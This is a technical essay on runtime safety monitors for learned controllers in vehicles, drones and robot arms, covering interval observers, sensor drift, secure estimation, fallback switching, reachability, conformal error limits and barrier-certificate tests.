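The soundness proof for an interval observer assumes that the model is correct and that the starting state, disturbance and sensor noise stay within given limits. Lan and colleagues also assume that the system is observable. If any of these assumptions is false, the monitor may raise an alarm, but the true state can also leave the bounds without triggering one, and the monitor then uses a wrong range as if it were guaranteed.

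### Breaking the assumptions one at a time

We can work this out for the earlier example of a vehicle with strong drag. The vehicle keeps 80% of its speed at each 0.1-second step, disturbances change its speed by at most 0.01 metres per second per step in either direction, and the position sensor is accurate to within 5 centimetres. With gains of 0.5 for position and 0 for speed, the intervals settle at widths of 0.12 metres for position and 0.1 metres per second for speed.

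When the noise and disturbance are both zero, the middle of their ranges, the true position is in the middle of its interval, 0.06 metres from either end. The sensor can shift a reading by up to another 0.05 metres, so the monitor accepts any reading within 0.11 metres of the middle.

The table breaks each assumption in turn, starting from these settled intervals.

| Assumption | Violation that raises no alarm | Effect on the bounds | Violation that raises an alarm |
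|---|---|---|---|
| Starting interval | The true speed starts 0.5 m/s above the middle of its interval | The true speed is outside for about a second | A starting error above about 0.85 m/s |
| Disturbance limit | A steady push adds 0.05 m/s per step | The true speed stays 0.25 m/s above the middle | A steady push above 0.11 m/s per step |
| Model | The vehicle keeps 90% of its speed per step, starting at 1 m/s | The true speed is outside for almost three seconds | The same error, starting above about 2.1 m/s |
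| Noise limit | Every reading is 0.1 m too high | The true position stays outside | A sudden error above 0.11 m |
| Observability | A speedometer replaces the position sensor | The bounds are correct, but the position interval keeps widening | None |

The disturbance row follows from where the speed and position errors settle under a steady push of w per step. The speed error grows until the 20% that drag removes at each step equals w, so it settles at w/0.2 = 5w. This adds 0.1 × 5w = 0.5w to the position error at each step, while the correction removes half the position error, so the position error settles at w. The disturbance can therefore reach 11 times its stated limit before the mismatch passes 0.11 metres. By then the speed is wrong by 0.55 metres per second, although its interval is only 0.1 wide.

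Most of the silent errors are in the speed, which no sensor measures. These errors matter because engineers use observers mainly to estimate unmeasured quantities. Engineers can guard against a strong push by setting a wider disturbance limit, but raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.05 makes the speed interval five times as wide.

A wrong starting interval is usually the least serious problem, because the observer's starting error fades over time. A wrong model or disturbance limit can keep producing errors for as long as the vehicle runs. If observability is lost, the bounds may stay too wide to be useful, but this doesn't make them wrong or trigger an alarm, because the soundness proof doesn't assume observability.

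### Sensor drift

Now suppose that every position reading is too high by a constant b, called a bias. Let s be the amount by which the bias has shifted the position bounds. At each step, the observer keeps half of the old shift and adds half of the bias:

s' = 0.5s + 0.5b.

The shift settles where s = 0.5s + 0.5b, which gives s = b. Both bounds are then off by the sensor's error, and the reading matches the estimate. With a bias of 0.1 metres, the true position is outside its bounds after two steps, and the monitor never raises an alarm.

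A sudden bias of 1 metre does raise an alarm. The mismatches at successive readings are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 metres, so the first four exceed the 0.11-metre threshold. But the alarm condition ends in less than half a second, while the bounds stay a metre off for as long as the bias lasts. Noise can also hide a jump. If the true position is near the lower bound and the noise is at its lowest, a jump of up to 0.22 metres can stay within the accepted range.

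A drift that grows by r metres per step is harder to catch. The mismatch m increases by r at each step, while the observer's correction halves what was there before:

m' = 0.5m + r, so m settles at r/0.5 = 2r.

The steady mismatch in this example is the drift per step divided by the position gain. With a limit of 0.11 metres, the monitor misses any drift below 0.055 metres per step, or 0.55 metres per second. A drift of 0.05 metres per step produces a mismatch of 0.10 metres. After ten seconds, the sensor is wrong by 5 metres and the bounds by 4.9 metres, although the interval is only 0.12 metres wide. Random noise would probably push some readings over the limit before then, but it isn't a reliable way to detect the drift.

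A lower gain makes the monitor more sensitive to drift. With a gain of 0.1, the steady mismatch is ten times the drift per step. The position interval widens to 0.2 metres, which raises the accepted mismatch to 0.15 metres. The monitor therefore detects drifts above 0.015 metres per step.

Engineers could also run a second copy of the observer that ignores the readings for a few seconds. Its accepted mismatch grows by only 0.005 metres per step, because drag keeps the speed interval narrow. If the copy starts just before a drift of 0.05 metres per step, the third reading is wrong by 0.15 metres, which exceeds the accepted mismatch of 0.125 metres, so the monitor raises an alarm.

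This depends on the model limiting the speed without using the sensor. For a vehicle with no drag and an unknown constant speed, a steadily drifting position sensor gives the same readings as a healthy sensor on a slightly faster vehicle. A constant bias of b metres, present from the start, gives the same readings as a healthy sensor on a vehicle b metres further along. Unless the starting interval rules out that position, no calculation using only that model and that sensor can reveal the bias, so the monitor needs another sensor.

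### How many sensors are enough?

If two sensors measure the same position and read 10 and 12 metres, at least one is wrong. The monitor can raise an alarm but can't determine whether the vehicle is at 10 metres or at 12. If a third sensor reads 10 and at most one of the three is wrong, the vehicle must be at 10 metres.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the general condition for recovering the state of a noiseless linear system when any q sensors may report false values of any size. The system must stay observable after any 2q sensors are removed. With q = 1, a monitor that relies only on position sensors needs at least three, so that one still measures the position after two are removed.

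The factor of two arises because the same readings can be consistent with two different states. Suppose two states would give different readings on only 2q sensors. An attacker can make q of those sensors match the first state and the other q match the second. All the readings are then consistent with either state if q sensors are false, so no method can choose between them. If the readings are consistent with two states, each with at most q false sensors, those states can differ on at most 2q sensors. So if every pair of states differs on more than 2q sensors, only one state is possible.

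The false sensors must therefore be a minority, at most one of three or four, or two of five. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost every linear system reaches this limit if its matrices can take any values. Vehicles are often exceptions because their matrices contain many zeros. For example, a vehicle might have three sensors, two for position and a speedometer, but the speedometer gives no information about where the vehicle started. Removing both position sensors makes the position unobservable, so the monitor cannot recover it if one of them has a constant bias. The speedometer can still help with drift, because the readings from a drifting position sensor imply the wrong speed.

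The same weakness is more serious in the cruise-control model of Lan and colleagues because it affects the measured gap to the lead car. Of the model's four sensor readings, only the gap reading depends on where the lead car is. If that reading has always been 5 metres too long, the monitor cannot distinguish the error from a lead car 5 metres further ahead. A correct starting interval would expose the error at the beginning of the drive, but an interval set from the same faulty sensor would not. With two more gap sensors, the monitor could recover the gap when one of the three is wrong.

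Real sensors are noisy, so healthy ones disagree slightly. If each healthy sensor is accurate to 0.05 metres, readings of 10.00, 10.04 and 10.13 give these intervals:

- 9.95 to 10.05
- 9.99 to 10.09
- 10.08 to 10.18

At most one sensor is false, so the true position lies in at least two of the intervals and therefore between 9.99 and 10.09. The monitor can work without identifying the false sensor, because any position in two of the three intervals is in the interval of at least one healthy sensor, and so is at most 0.1 metres from the true position. This limit holds however slowly the false sensor drifts.

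Checking the condition takes a lot of computation for large systems because the straightforward method may have to test every subset of sensors, which means 16 subsets for four sensors and about a million for 20. Fawzi and colleagues say a much faster general method is unlikely to exist, but a car with only a few relevant sensors doesn't need one. They assume that the set of sensors giving false readings stays the same over time. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) reaches the same limit without that assumption.

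The more practical problem is choosing q. Three GPS receivers on one vehicle's roof may all give false readings under the same bridge, even though the engineers designed for only one false sensor. Sensors that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) applies this kind of observability condition to runtime assurance, where the monitor must decide from possibly false measurements when to take control from a learned controller.

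### Why a poor command raises no alarm

Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second, 38 metres apart, which is exactly the gap the cruise controller should keep. The network then wrongly commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the highest permitted value.

The command is within its limits, and it is the command that the network really computed, so the fault tests find nothing. The closing speed after t seconds is 2t and the gap is 38 − t². A monitor that raises an alarm when braking at 3 metres per second squared would only just keep the cars 5 metres apart waits until

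38 − t² − (2t)²/6 = 5, so t ≈ 4.4 seconds.

By then the gap has halved to about 18 metres, the cars are closing at almost 9 metres per second, and most passengers would already have been uncomfortable enough to complain.

Waiting also has advantages. The monitor can work without identifying the best command, and it avoids a false alarm if the network corrects its own mistake after two seconds, before anything dangerous happens. Engineers can also use the same monitor for different kinds of controller. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) tested one monitor with a neural network that steers from camera images, a conventional path follower and a program that heads for the widest gap. The monitor checked what each command would do to the car, without analysing the controllers themselves.

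However, the monitor allows driving that is bad but not dangerous. A network that continually speeds up and brakes could make passengers sick without triggering an alarm. The scheme is also safe only if the alarm comes early enough for the fallback to work.

### Why one step of warning can be too short

In Lan and colleagues' cruise-control system, the next-step prediction reaches only a tenth of a second ahead, and the strongest braking is 3 metres per second squared.

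Suppose the car is closing on the one ahead at 10 metres per second, and the car ahead keeps its speed. If the system can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 10/3 ≈ 3.3 seconds, or 33 steps, to slow to the speed of the car ahead, and the gap shrinks by 10²/(2 × 3) ≈ 16.7 metres in that time. If the cars must stay 5 metres apart, a monitor with perfect measurements that looks one step ahead raises the alarm at a gap of about 6 metres. The car then brakes as hard as the system allows, but it hits the other car two thirds of a second later, still closing at 8 metres per second.

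As in the runway example, the monitor can avoid this by allowing for the braking distance:

g − c²/6 ≥ 5,

where g is the gap and c the closing speed, both in metric units. If c is zero or negative, the condition is just g ≥ 5. With bounds from an observer, the monitor uses the lowest possible gap and the highest possible closing speed. If the gap is at least 24 metres and the closing speed is between 9.8 and 10.4 metres per second, the result is 24 − 18.0 = 6.0, so the car is safe. But a response delay of a tenth of a second uses up another metre, and then the margin is gone. The uncertainty in the speed matters too, since the braking distance at 10.4 metres per second is 2 metres longer than at 9.8.

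In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) call a set of states recoverable if all of them are safe and the fallback always keeps the plant inside the set. The states that meet the braking condition form such a set. While the car brakes, the gap and c²/6 both shrink at the rate c, so their difference stays constant. The monitor lets the network act only if the next state will still be in the set. Otherwise, the fallback takes over from the current state, which is still recoverable.

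The common policy of checking only whether the network's next state is safe can fail to prevent a crash. The network can move the plant to a state that is safe in itself, but from which both the network and the fallback lead to a crash. Checking a fixed number of steps ahead doesn't solve this in general, because the path to the crash could be longer. For a particular car with a known stopping time, a long enough horizon can work. The general remedy is to check what would happen if the fallback took over, as the F-16 software does.

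The gatekeeper method combines both predictions. According to *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), the monitor searches for the longest time the network can continue before switching to the fallback while the whole resulting path is still certified as safe. If that time is greater than zero, the network keeps control; otherwise, the fallback takes over at once.

A recoverable set can also cause needless switches. If the fallback can only brake, the monitor must take over just before braking would become insufficient, even if the network was going to steer safely around the obstacle. Miller and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to decide when to switch between two conventional controllers, rewarding it for using the untrusted controller and heavily penalizing safety violations. It often used the untrusted controller over 50% more than the older methods did and caused no violations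 in the tests they report. However, this approach uses a neural network for the switching logic, which is the part of the Simplex arrangement that engineers most want to keep simple.

The other driver's behaviour can matter more than any of these refinements. The braking condition assumes that the car ahead keeps its speed. Suppose instead that it brakes to a stop from 20 metres per second at 3 metres per second squared, and the car behind brakes equally hard from 30. They need 67 and 150 metres to stop, so the gap shrinks by 83 metres instead of 16.7. A monitor that allowed for this would require a gap of 88 metres, but the cruise controller's target gap at 30 metres per second is only 52 metres.

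### Computing the reachable states while driving

The braking formula works because the cars move along a line. For a car that also steers between walls and other vehicles, the monitor can compute a reachable set, which contains every state the car could reach within a given time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes such computations as a concrete basis for switching to the fallback and mentions RusTReach, which combines them with a learned navigation controller.

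Lan and colleagues write that reachability analysis is computationally expensive and that researchers have carried it out offline. That is too pessimistic for short predictions. Musau and colleagues ran the analysis on a car one tenth of normal size, with a small onboard computer, a Jetson TX2. The car's controller issued 20 commands per second. For each command, the monitor did the following:

1. It assumed that the command would stay the same for one second, which was enough for the car to stop from speeds below 1.5 metres per second.
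2. It divided that second into ten intervals and computed a box around all the positions the car could occupy in each.
3. It checked whether any box touched a wall, an obstacle or the predicted boxes of another car, which it assumed would keep its speed and direction.
4. It halved the intervals and repeated the calculation while time remained, because shorter intervals give tighter boxes and can clear a false alarm.

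If the final result was unsafe, a simpler controller took over. It kept control until the original controller's commands had passed the check for 1.5 seconds, to prevent rapid switching.

The researchers limited the calculation to 25 milliseconds, half the 50 milliseconds between commands, and also tried a limit of 10 milliseconds. They made 30 one-minute runs with each limit.

| Budget | Car speed | Mean time | Longest time in a run (average) | Over budget |
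|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.5 m/s | 5.1 ms | 10.9 ms | 0.58% |
| 10 ms | 1.0 m/s | 5.6 ms | 14.4 ms | 1.61% |
| 25 ms | 0.5 m/s | 10.4 ms | 24.4 ms | 0.00% |
| 25 ms | 1.0 m/s | 9.4 ms | 31.6 ms | 0.03% |

The monitor is fast enough for this car, but the mean times somewhat understate how long it takes to check a safe path. Each pass stops as soon as it finds a possible collision, which happened often because the track was so narrow. On a safe path, the monitor has to examine every box. The computer also ran ordinary Linux, which can't guarantee that a task will finish on time, so a check could take longer than the longest time observed.

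Musau and colleagues tested for collisions in simulation, with five one-minute runs in each of 12 settings. Their published rates imply that the camera-based network collided in 41 of 60 runs without the monitor and in 12 of 60 with it. Nobody had verified the fallback controller, so the remaining collisions do not show that the boxes were wrong. In later tests, predicting further ahead eliminated all collisions, but the fallback then drove much more of the time.

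In two settings, the monitor seems to have made things worse. At 0.5 metres per second, in the runs with fewer other cars, the gap-seeking program had no collisions without the monitor but collided in all ten runs with it. The paper doesn't explain this. The fallback drove at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stopped within half a metre of an obstacle, while the other cars travelled at 0.5, so they may have run into the monitored car.

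Aircraft need longer predictions, typically 5 to 20 seconds for drones. In *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) find these too slow to compute in flight. They propose computing tables in advance that list how far the drone could move from its starting point for each range of speeds and accelerations. In flight, the monitor looks up the displacement and adds it to the drone's current position. This works because the displacement doesn't depend on where the drone starts. But a table covers only the wind and other disturbances that the engineers included. The monitor also has to assume what commands will follow, and Baheri and colleagues suggest assuming either that the current command continues or that all control stops.

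Like the observer, online reachability needs a correct model and a starting set that contains the true state, so a drifting position sensor shifts every predicted box by the sensor's error. Engineers can allow for an uncertain model by giving its parameters ranges instead of single values, but the boxes then grow quickly. Musau and colleagues measured how often the camera-based network kept control as they widened these ranges, using either the car's true position from the simulator or an estimate from its sensors.

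| Parameter uncertainty | Network in control, true position | Network in control, estimated position |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 40% | 37% | 18% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

With 45% parameter uncertainty and an estimated position, the typical total area of the boxes was about 240 times as large as with no parameter uncertainty, and the fallback drove almost all the time.

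## Can the state be bounded from images or with an uncertain model?

An interval observer needs a known matrix C that links the state x to the measurements y, as in y = Cx + n. For a position sensor, C selects the position from the state. For a camera, y would be a list of pixel values, 240,000 for a 400 × 600 greyscale image, and nobody can write down a matrix that produces them from the state. When an aircraft moves a metre to the left, the pixels change by amounts that depend on the light, the weather and the paint on the runway, none of which are part of the state.

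*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) describes an exception. Its method uses one black-and-white image to compute a set that must contain the camera's true pose (its position and orientation). Engineers need to know the exact shape of the target in view and the properties of the camera. Before operation, they divide the possible poses into small boxes and compute where the target could appear in the image for each box. During operation, the method discards every box that could not have produced the observed image and uses the target's corners to narrow the rest. The guarantee holds if the noise in the image stays within a stated limit. The method might suit landing on a pad of known size, but not driving among unfamiliar vehicles.

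### The camera as a position sensor

The usual answer is to let a neural network estimate the position from the picture and to treat the camera and network together as one sensor. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, write the network's output as

y = g(x) + v,

where g(x) is the true value of the quantity that the network estimates, such as the distance from the centreline, and v is the network's error. If engineers have a limit for v, the observer can use the estimate like any other noisy reading.

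Designers have to get the limit on the network's error from data. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) explored how to derive a worst-case error from the density of the data. Many later methods use conformal calibration, which designers also use to set alarm thresholds for anomaly scores. For this calibration, designers run the network where they know the true position, such as in a simulator, and record its errors.

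Suppose they have 999 errors, and the next error is exchangeable with them. By the same ranking argument as for anomaly scores, it is no larger than the 950th smallest with 95% probability. If that value is 0.8 metres, the observer uses noise limits of ±0.8 metres. For the earlier vehicle with strong drag, the position interval then settles at

δ_p = 0.5δ_p + 0.01 + 0.5 × 1.6, so δ_p = 1.62 metres,

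compared with 0.12 metres for the more precise position sensor.

Engineers can also bound the error of the whole state estimate, including quantities the camera does not show. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses data to calibrate the bound for a given estimator. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) designs the observer gain so that an error that starts inside a constrained zonotope stays there.

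### One frame or a whole run?

The 95% applies to a single frame, but the observer's soundness proof fails if even one error exceeds the limit. If the errors in a run of 100 frames were independent, the probability that all of them stayed within the limit would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

Failures in different frames are not independent, so engineers add up the frames' failure probabilities, which is valid for any kind of dependence. To keep the total over 100 frames at 5%, the limit for each frame must hold with 99.95% probability. Since 0.9995 × 1,000 = 999.5, which rounds up to 1,000, the limit would have to be the 1,000th smallest error. There are only 999 errors, so the data give no finite limit. Even the largest of them is too low, because a new error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it, twice the permitted 0.05%.

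With 1,999 errors, the limit would be the largest of them. Each error has to come from a different run, because frames within a run resemble one another. A run of 600 frames, or one minute at 10 frames per second, would require 11,999 calibration runs.

Geng and colleagues instead record only the largest error of each run. With 999 runs, they would take the 950th smallest of these as the limit. A new run's largest error, and therefore every error in that run, stays within the limit with 95% probability. The frames in a run can depend on each other in any way, as in FIPER's calibration.

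| Guarantee | Calibration | Fewest runs for a finite limit |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for one frame | One error from each run | 19 |
| 95% for all 100 frames | Each frame at 99.95% | 1,999 |
| 95% for all 100 frames | Largest error of each run | 19 |

The drawback is a wider limit. Suppose the network is usually accurate to 0.3 metres, but a shadow causes an error of 2 metres at some point in most runs. The limit is then at least 2 metres, and the observer has to allow for that error in every frame. In the example with drag, the position interval would be about 4 metres wide.

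Whole runs also take longer to collect than single frames. *SAVER* needed two hours for 381 simulated taxi runs with TaxiNet, so 999 would have taken more than five hours. On a real runway, the aircraft would have to return to the start between runs.

The guarantee also lasts only as long as the calibration runs did. If those were ten seconds long, an hour of driving contains 360 such runs, and on average up to 18 of them could break a limit that holds with 95% probability.

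### Different limits for different places

If a network is accurate in some places and poor in others, a single error limit is looser than necessary where the network is accurate. A high overall success rate can also hide failures concentrated in one region. If a tenth of all frames come from close to the runway edge, a limit that fails in half of these and never anywhere else still holds in 95% of frames. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) found that the perception errors of robots following a leader by camera varied much more near the safety boundary than well inside it, so its method calibrates a separate limit for each region.

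Geng and colleagues combine regions with whole runs. They divide the 5% among the regions and record each run's largest error in each region. With seven regions and equal shares, each share is about 0.7%, so a finite limit for a region requires at least 139 runs. An optimisation program chooses the regions and has to avoid those with too little data.

The researchers tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car has to roll back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. One network estimated the car's position from pictures, and another computed the thrust. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate the limits and 2,000 to test them. Then they computed the set of positions the car could reach at each step.

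With seven regions, the widths of these sets totaled 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an older method that varies the limit with time. The errors stayed within the limits in 95.2% of test runs for the new method and 94.2% for the old one, both close to the 95% target. With only two regions, the new method's total width was at least 9.5, much worse than the old method's.

The calculation with seven regions took 256 hours, so it should be done before deployment. A runtime monitor could then use the regional limits directly, taking the largest limit of any region that its current state interval touches.

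### When conditions no longer match the calibration

The position network in this test was trained on sharp pictures, while the calibration and test runs both used blurred ones. The limits still held because the calibration data included the errors that blur causes. A network can therefore work outside its training distribution without invalidating the limit, as long as the calibration runs match the conditions of use. If the calibration runs had used sharp pictures and the test runs blurred ones, the 95% figure would no longer have applied.

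*SAVER* shows how specific such a result can be. Its simulated aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline and taxied 100 metres. The tool could not confirm that the aircraft would end up within 1 metre of the line with 90% probability, and had to widen the range to about 2 metres. That figure applies to one starting position and one kind of random pixel noise, so covering fog or a long shadow would require new runs.

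Suppose engineers calibrated a limit of 0.8 metres on the network's error in daylight, and at dusk the error slowly grows to 3 metres. As with a drifting sensor, the observer follows the network's estimate, and the true position ends up outside the bounds, possibly without an alarm. A monitor that bounds the state from images therefore depends on the distribution of its inputs, unlike an observer with ordinary sensors. An out-of-distribution (OOD) check on the images could warn that the limit may not apply, but would have the same weaknesses as any other OOD check.

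The calibration also depends on the controller. Geng and colleagues recorded their runs with the same controller that the system would use later. A retrained or fallback controller may steer the car to places those runs rarely visited, so engineers have less freedom to replace the controller than they do when using Xiang's observer.

The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests robust conformal prediction for the gap between simulation and reality. In a simple version, engineers assume that every event's probability differs by at most 3 percentage points between calibration and use. They then calibrate at 98% to guarantee 95%, using the 980th smallest of 999 errors instead of the 950th. However, they have to justify the 3-point limit, and a change from noon to dusk could easily exceed it. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) does not assume a fixed error limit and adapts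 the control when camera measurements are out-of-distribution.

### Learning the model while bounding the state

The equations of motion can be uncertain too. Engineers could cover an unknown effect with a larger disturbance limit, but that permanently widens the intervals. *Interval Observers for Simultaneous State and Model Estimation* (Khajenejad, Jin and Yong, 2020) proposes an observer that learns bounds on the unknown part of the model while it bounds the state. *Computationally Efficient State and Model Estimation via Interval Observers* (Khajenejad and Jin, 2025) presents a much faster version.

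Their main assumption is a limit on how steeply the unknown function can change. Suppose a car's drag varies with speed in an unknown way, but by at most 0.1 metres per second squared for each metre per second. If earlier data show that the drag is between 1.0 and 1.2 at 10 metres per second, it must be between 0.8 and 1.4 at 12 metres per second. If other data show that it is between 1.3 and 1.5 at 13 metres per second, it must be between 1.2 and 1.6 at 12 metres per second. Both ranges must contain the true value at 12 metres per second, so it lies between 1.2 and 1.4.

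Each new data point can narrow the range but never widen it. The observer uses the range to compute the next state interval, and that interval supplies the next data point.

These bounds are sound if the steepness limit, the noise limits and the starting interval are correct and the unknown function stays the same. If the tyres lose pressure during the drive, the old data points no longer match the function. The upper bound may eventually fall below the lower one, which would reveal the change, but the bounds could be wrong for a while before that. According to the paper, engineers can estimate the steepness limit from data if they don't know it. But an estimate from limited data can miss a steep stretch between two data points.

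Khajenejad and Jin tested the observer on a simulated predator–prey model with two populations and an unknown input. The observer processed 2,000 time steps in 0.2 seconds, while the 2020 method had produced no result when they stopped it after almost ten hours. Over 250 steps, the 2020 method gave tighter bounds but took 1,081 seconds (18 minutes, not "almost three hours" as the paper says), compared with 0.12 seconds for the observer. Noisy sensors measured both populations and the sine of the unknown input, so the test was much easier than bounding a quantity that no sensor measures.

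The paper also gives a condition for choosing gains that keep the intervals from growing. No gains can satisfy the condition as printed, because it bounds the next width of the unknown input's interval by the current width plus other non-negative terms, which can never show that the interval shrinks. The gains reported for the test presumably come from a different version of the condition. The bounds are sound for any gains, but it remains unclear whether they stay narrow.

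### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can show that a system stays safe without the need to compute its future states. It is a function B of the state, and how B changes over time rules out a dangerous state or makes one unlikely. The braking condition for cruise control works similarly, because a car that starts with enough margin keeps it while it brakes.

For a system with random disturbances, B has to meet three conditions:

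- It is never negative.
- It is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- Its expected value at the next step is never higher than its current value.

From a state where B is 0.1, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 10%. This follows from Ville's inequality, because B is never negative, its expected value never increases, and it would have to grow tenfold to reach 1.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, give a simple example. The state is a number x that must stay between −1 and 1, and its next value is

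x' = r x(1 − x²),

where r is random and evenly spread between −1 and 2. Take B = x². The average of r² is exactly 1, so the expected next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², which is never more than x². Starting from x = 0.4, the system leaves the safe range with a probability of at most 0.16.

In fact it never leaves, so the certificate is valid but pessimistic. The largest possible value of x(1 − x²) is about 0.385 and r is at most 2, so x' cannot exceed 0.77.

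For more complicated systems, engineers can train a neural network to serve as B. The network may meet the conditions at the states in its training data but not elsewhere, or the plant may change after training. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2025) use a monitor to find behaviour that violates the safety property, then retrain both the controller and the certificate on it. With random disturbances, a single rise in B doesn't show that the conditions are broken, because they only require that B not rise on average.

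### Testing a learned barrier during operation

Cao and colleagues therefore turned the third condition into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that at every step, given everything observed so far, the expected next value of B is no higher than its current value. A gambler bets against this. If B changes by δ in a step, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λδ,

where λ is zero or more and the monitor chooses it before it observes δ. Under the null hypothesis this factor averages at most 1, so Ville's inequality again gives a threshold of 20 for a 5% limit on false alarms per run.

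The guarantee needs no calibration set, and it holds even when successive steps depend on each other, because the null hypothesis takes the past into account. In Cai and Koutsoukos's test on camera frames, such dependence made the bets unfair.

The monitor raises λ when B has recently been rising and stops betting when B has been falling. It also keeps λ at or below 1/B so the wealth can never become negative. This cap limits how fast it can detect a problem. If B rises steadily from 0.1 to 1, even the largest permitted bets multiply the wealth by only ten, so the system reaches the unsafe region before the wealth reaches the alarm threshold of 20. A certificate that starts at 0.1 allows a 10% chance of reaching the unsafe region, so one such failure is not strong enough evidence to reject it at the 5% level. The monitor does better when B goes up and down, because it can increase its wealth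 during each rise and stop betting during the falls.

The researchers tested the monitor on simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. The table gives the results for a constant threshold of 20.

| System | Certificate | Highest alarm rate for any starting state | Starting states with a rate above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | valid | 0.9% | 0% |
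| Oscillator | valid | 0% | 0% |
| Same oscillator, with an extra push from step 100 | invalid | 92.0% | 82.1% |
| Second oscillator, with learned controller and barrier | invalid | 96.3% | 79.0% |

The false-alarm rates are well within the guarantee. But an alarm means only that the certificate is wrong, and the system may still be safe. The oscillator with the extra push never left its safe region, although the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs with a stricter threshold. In the second oscillator, 42.9% of runs left the safe region, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%. Retraining the controller and barrier on the recorded runs reduced it to 0.04%.

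Cao and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. They added faults, such as rotating the movement commands by 90 to 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. When the alarm went off, the robot stopped and locked its joints.

Here the researchers also varied the threshold over the 300 steps of a run. A threshold that starts low gives earlier alarms but a weaker guarantee.

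| Threshold | Guaranteed limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 of 180 |
| Starts high, then falls | 10% | 65 of 180 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| Starts low, then rises | 27% | 19 of 180 |

The best safety result therefore came with a false-alarm limit of 27%, which would be hard to accept in a factory. The actual rate was probably much lower, as no fault-free run raised an alarm. Many of the remaining exits happened within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. Stopping the arm also did not help it complete its task, which it did in 10 of the 180 faulty runs with the monitor and 12 without it. After the researchers corrected the controller's outputs using the recorded runs, the arm completed its task in 101 runs and left the workspace once.

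The monitor adds only 0.43 milliseconds per step, but it needs the state to compute B. With a camera, it would have to use an estimate of the state, and B could then rise or fall because of perception error rather than a change in the plant. Cao and colleagues leave systems with incomplete measurements to future work.

### Predicting whether danger is reachable

In *Neural Predictive Monitoring*, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues train a neural network to predict whether the system can reach an unsafe state from its current state within a given time. Online reachability analysis calculates this while the system runs, which can be too slow for complicated systems. Bortolussi and colleagues do the slow calculation in advance. They sample many states, use a verification tool or a simulator to label each one as dangerous or not, and train the network on these labels.

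The network sometimes makes mistakes, and the worst is calling a dangerous state safe. The monitor therefore uses conformal calibration to compute a p-value for each of the two labels, and from these it computes credibility and confidence. Credibility is the p-value of the predicted label, and confidence is 1 minus the p-value of the other label.

| p-value for "safe" | p-value for "dangerous" | Confidence | Credibility | Interpretation |
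|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.60 | Only "safe" fits the calibration data |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Both labels fit |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.03 | Neither label fits, so the state may be unfamiliar |

The monitor rejects a prediction if either number is too low. It learns the two thresholds from the network's mistakes on the calibration set. In the last row, the confidence is 0.99 although the prediction deserves little trust, so confidence should not be read as the probability that the prediction is correct.

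In five case studies, the network made 49.4 errors on average, and the rejection rule missed 1.4 of them. Computing the two numbers took about a millisecond. However, the monitor rejected between 3.5% and 9.9% of all predictions, and most of these were correct. At ten predictions per second, even 3.5% means a rejection about every three seconds. If each one triggered the fallback, the system would be almost unusable. Retraining the network with uncertain states added to the training data cut the rejection rates to between 0.5% and 2.7% and also reduced the number of errors.

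The statistical guarantee assumes that states encountered in operation are exchangeable with the sampled states. Successive states on one drive are not exchangeable, for the same reason that successive camera frames are not. The labels also come from a model of the system. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the network can classify a dangerous state as safe with high confidence and high credibility, because the calibration labels contain the same mistake. Cao and colleagues' monitor could in principle detect weak brakes, since it tests the barrier against the system's actual behaviour, but it would need time to collect the evidence.
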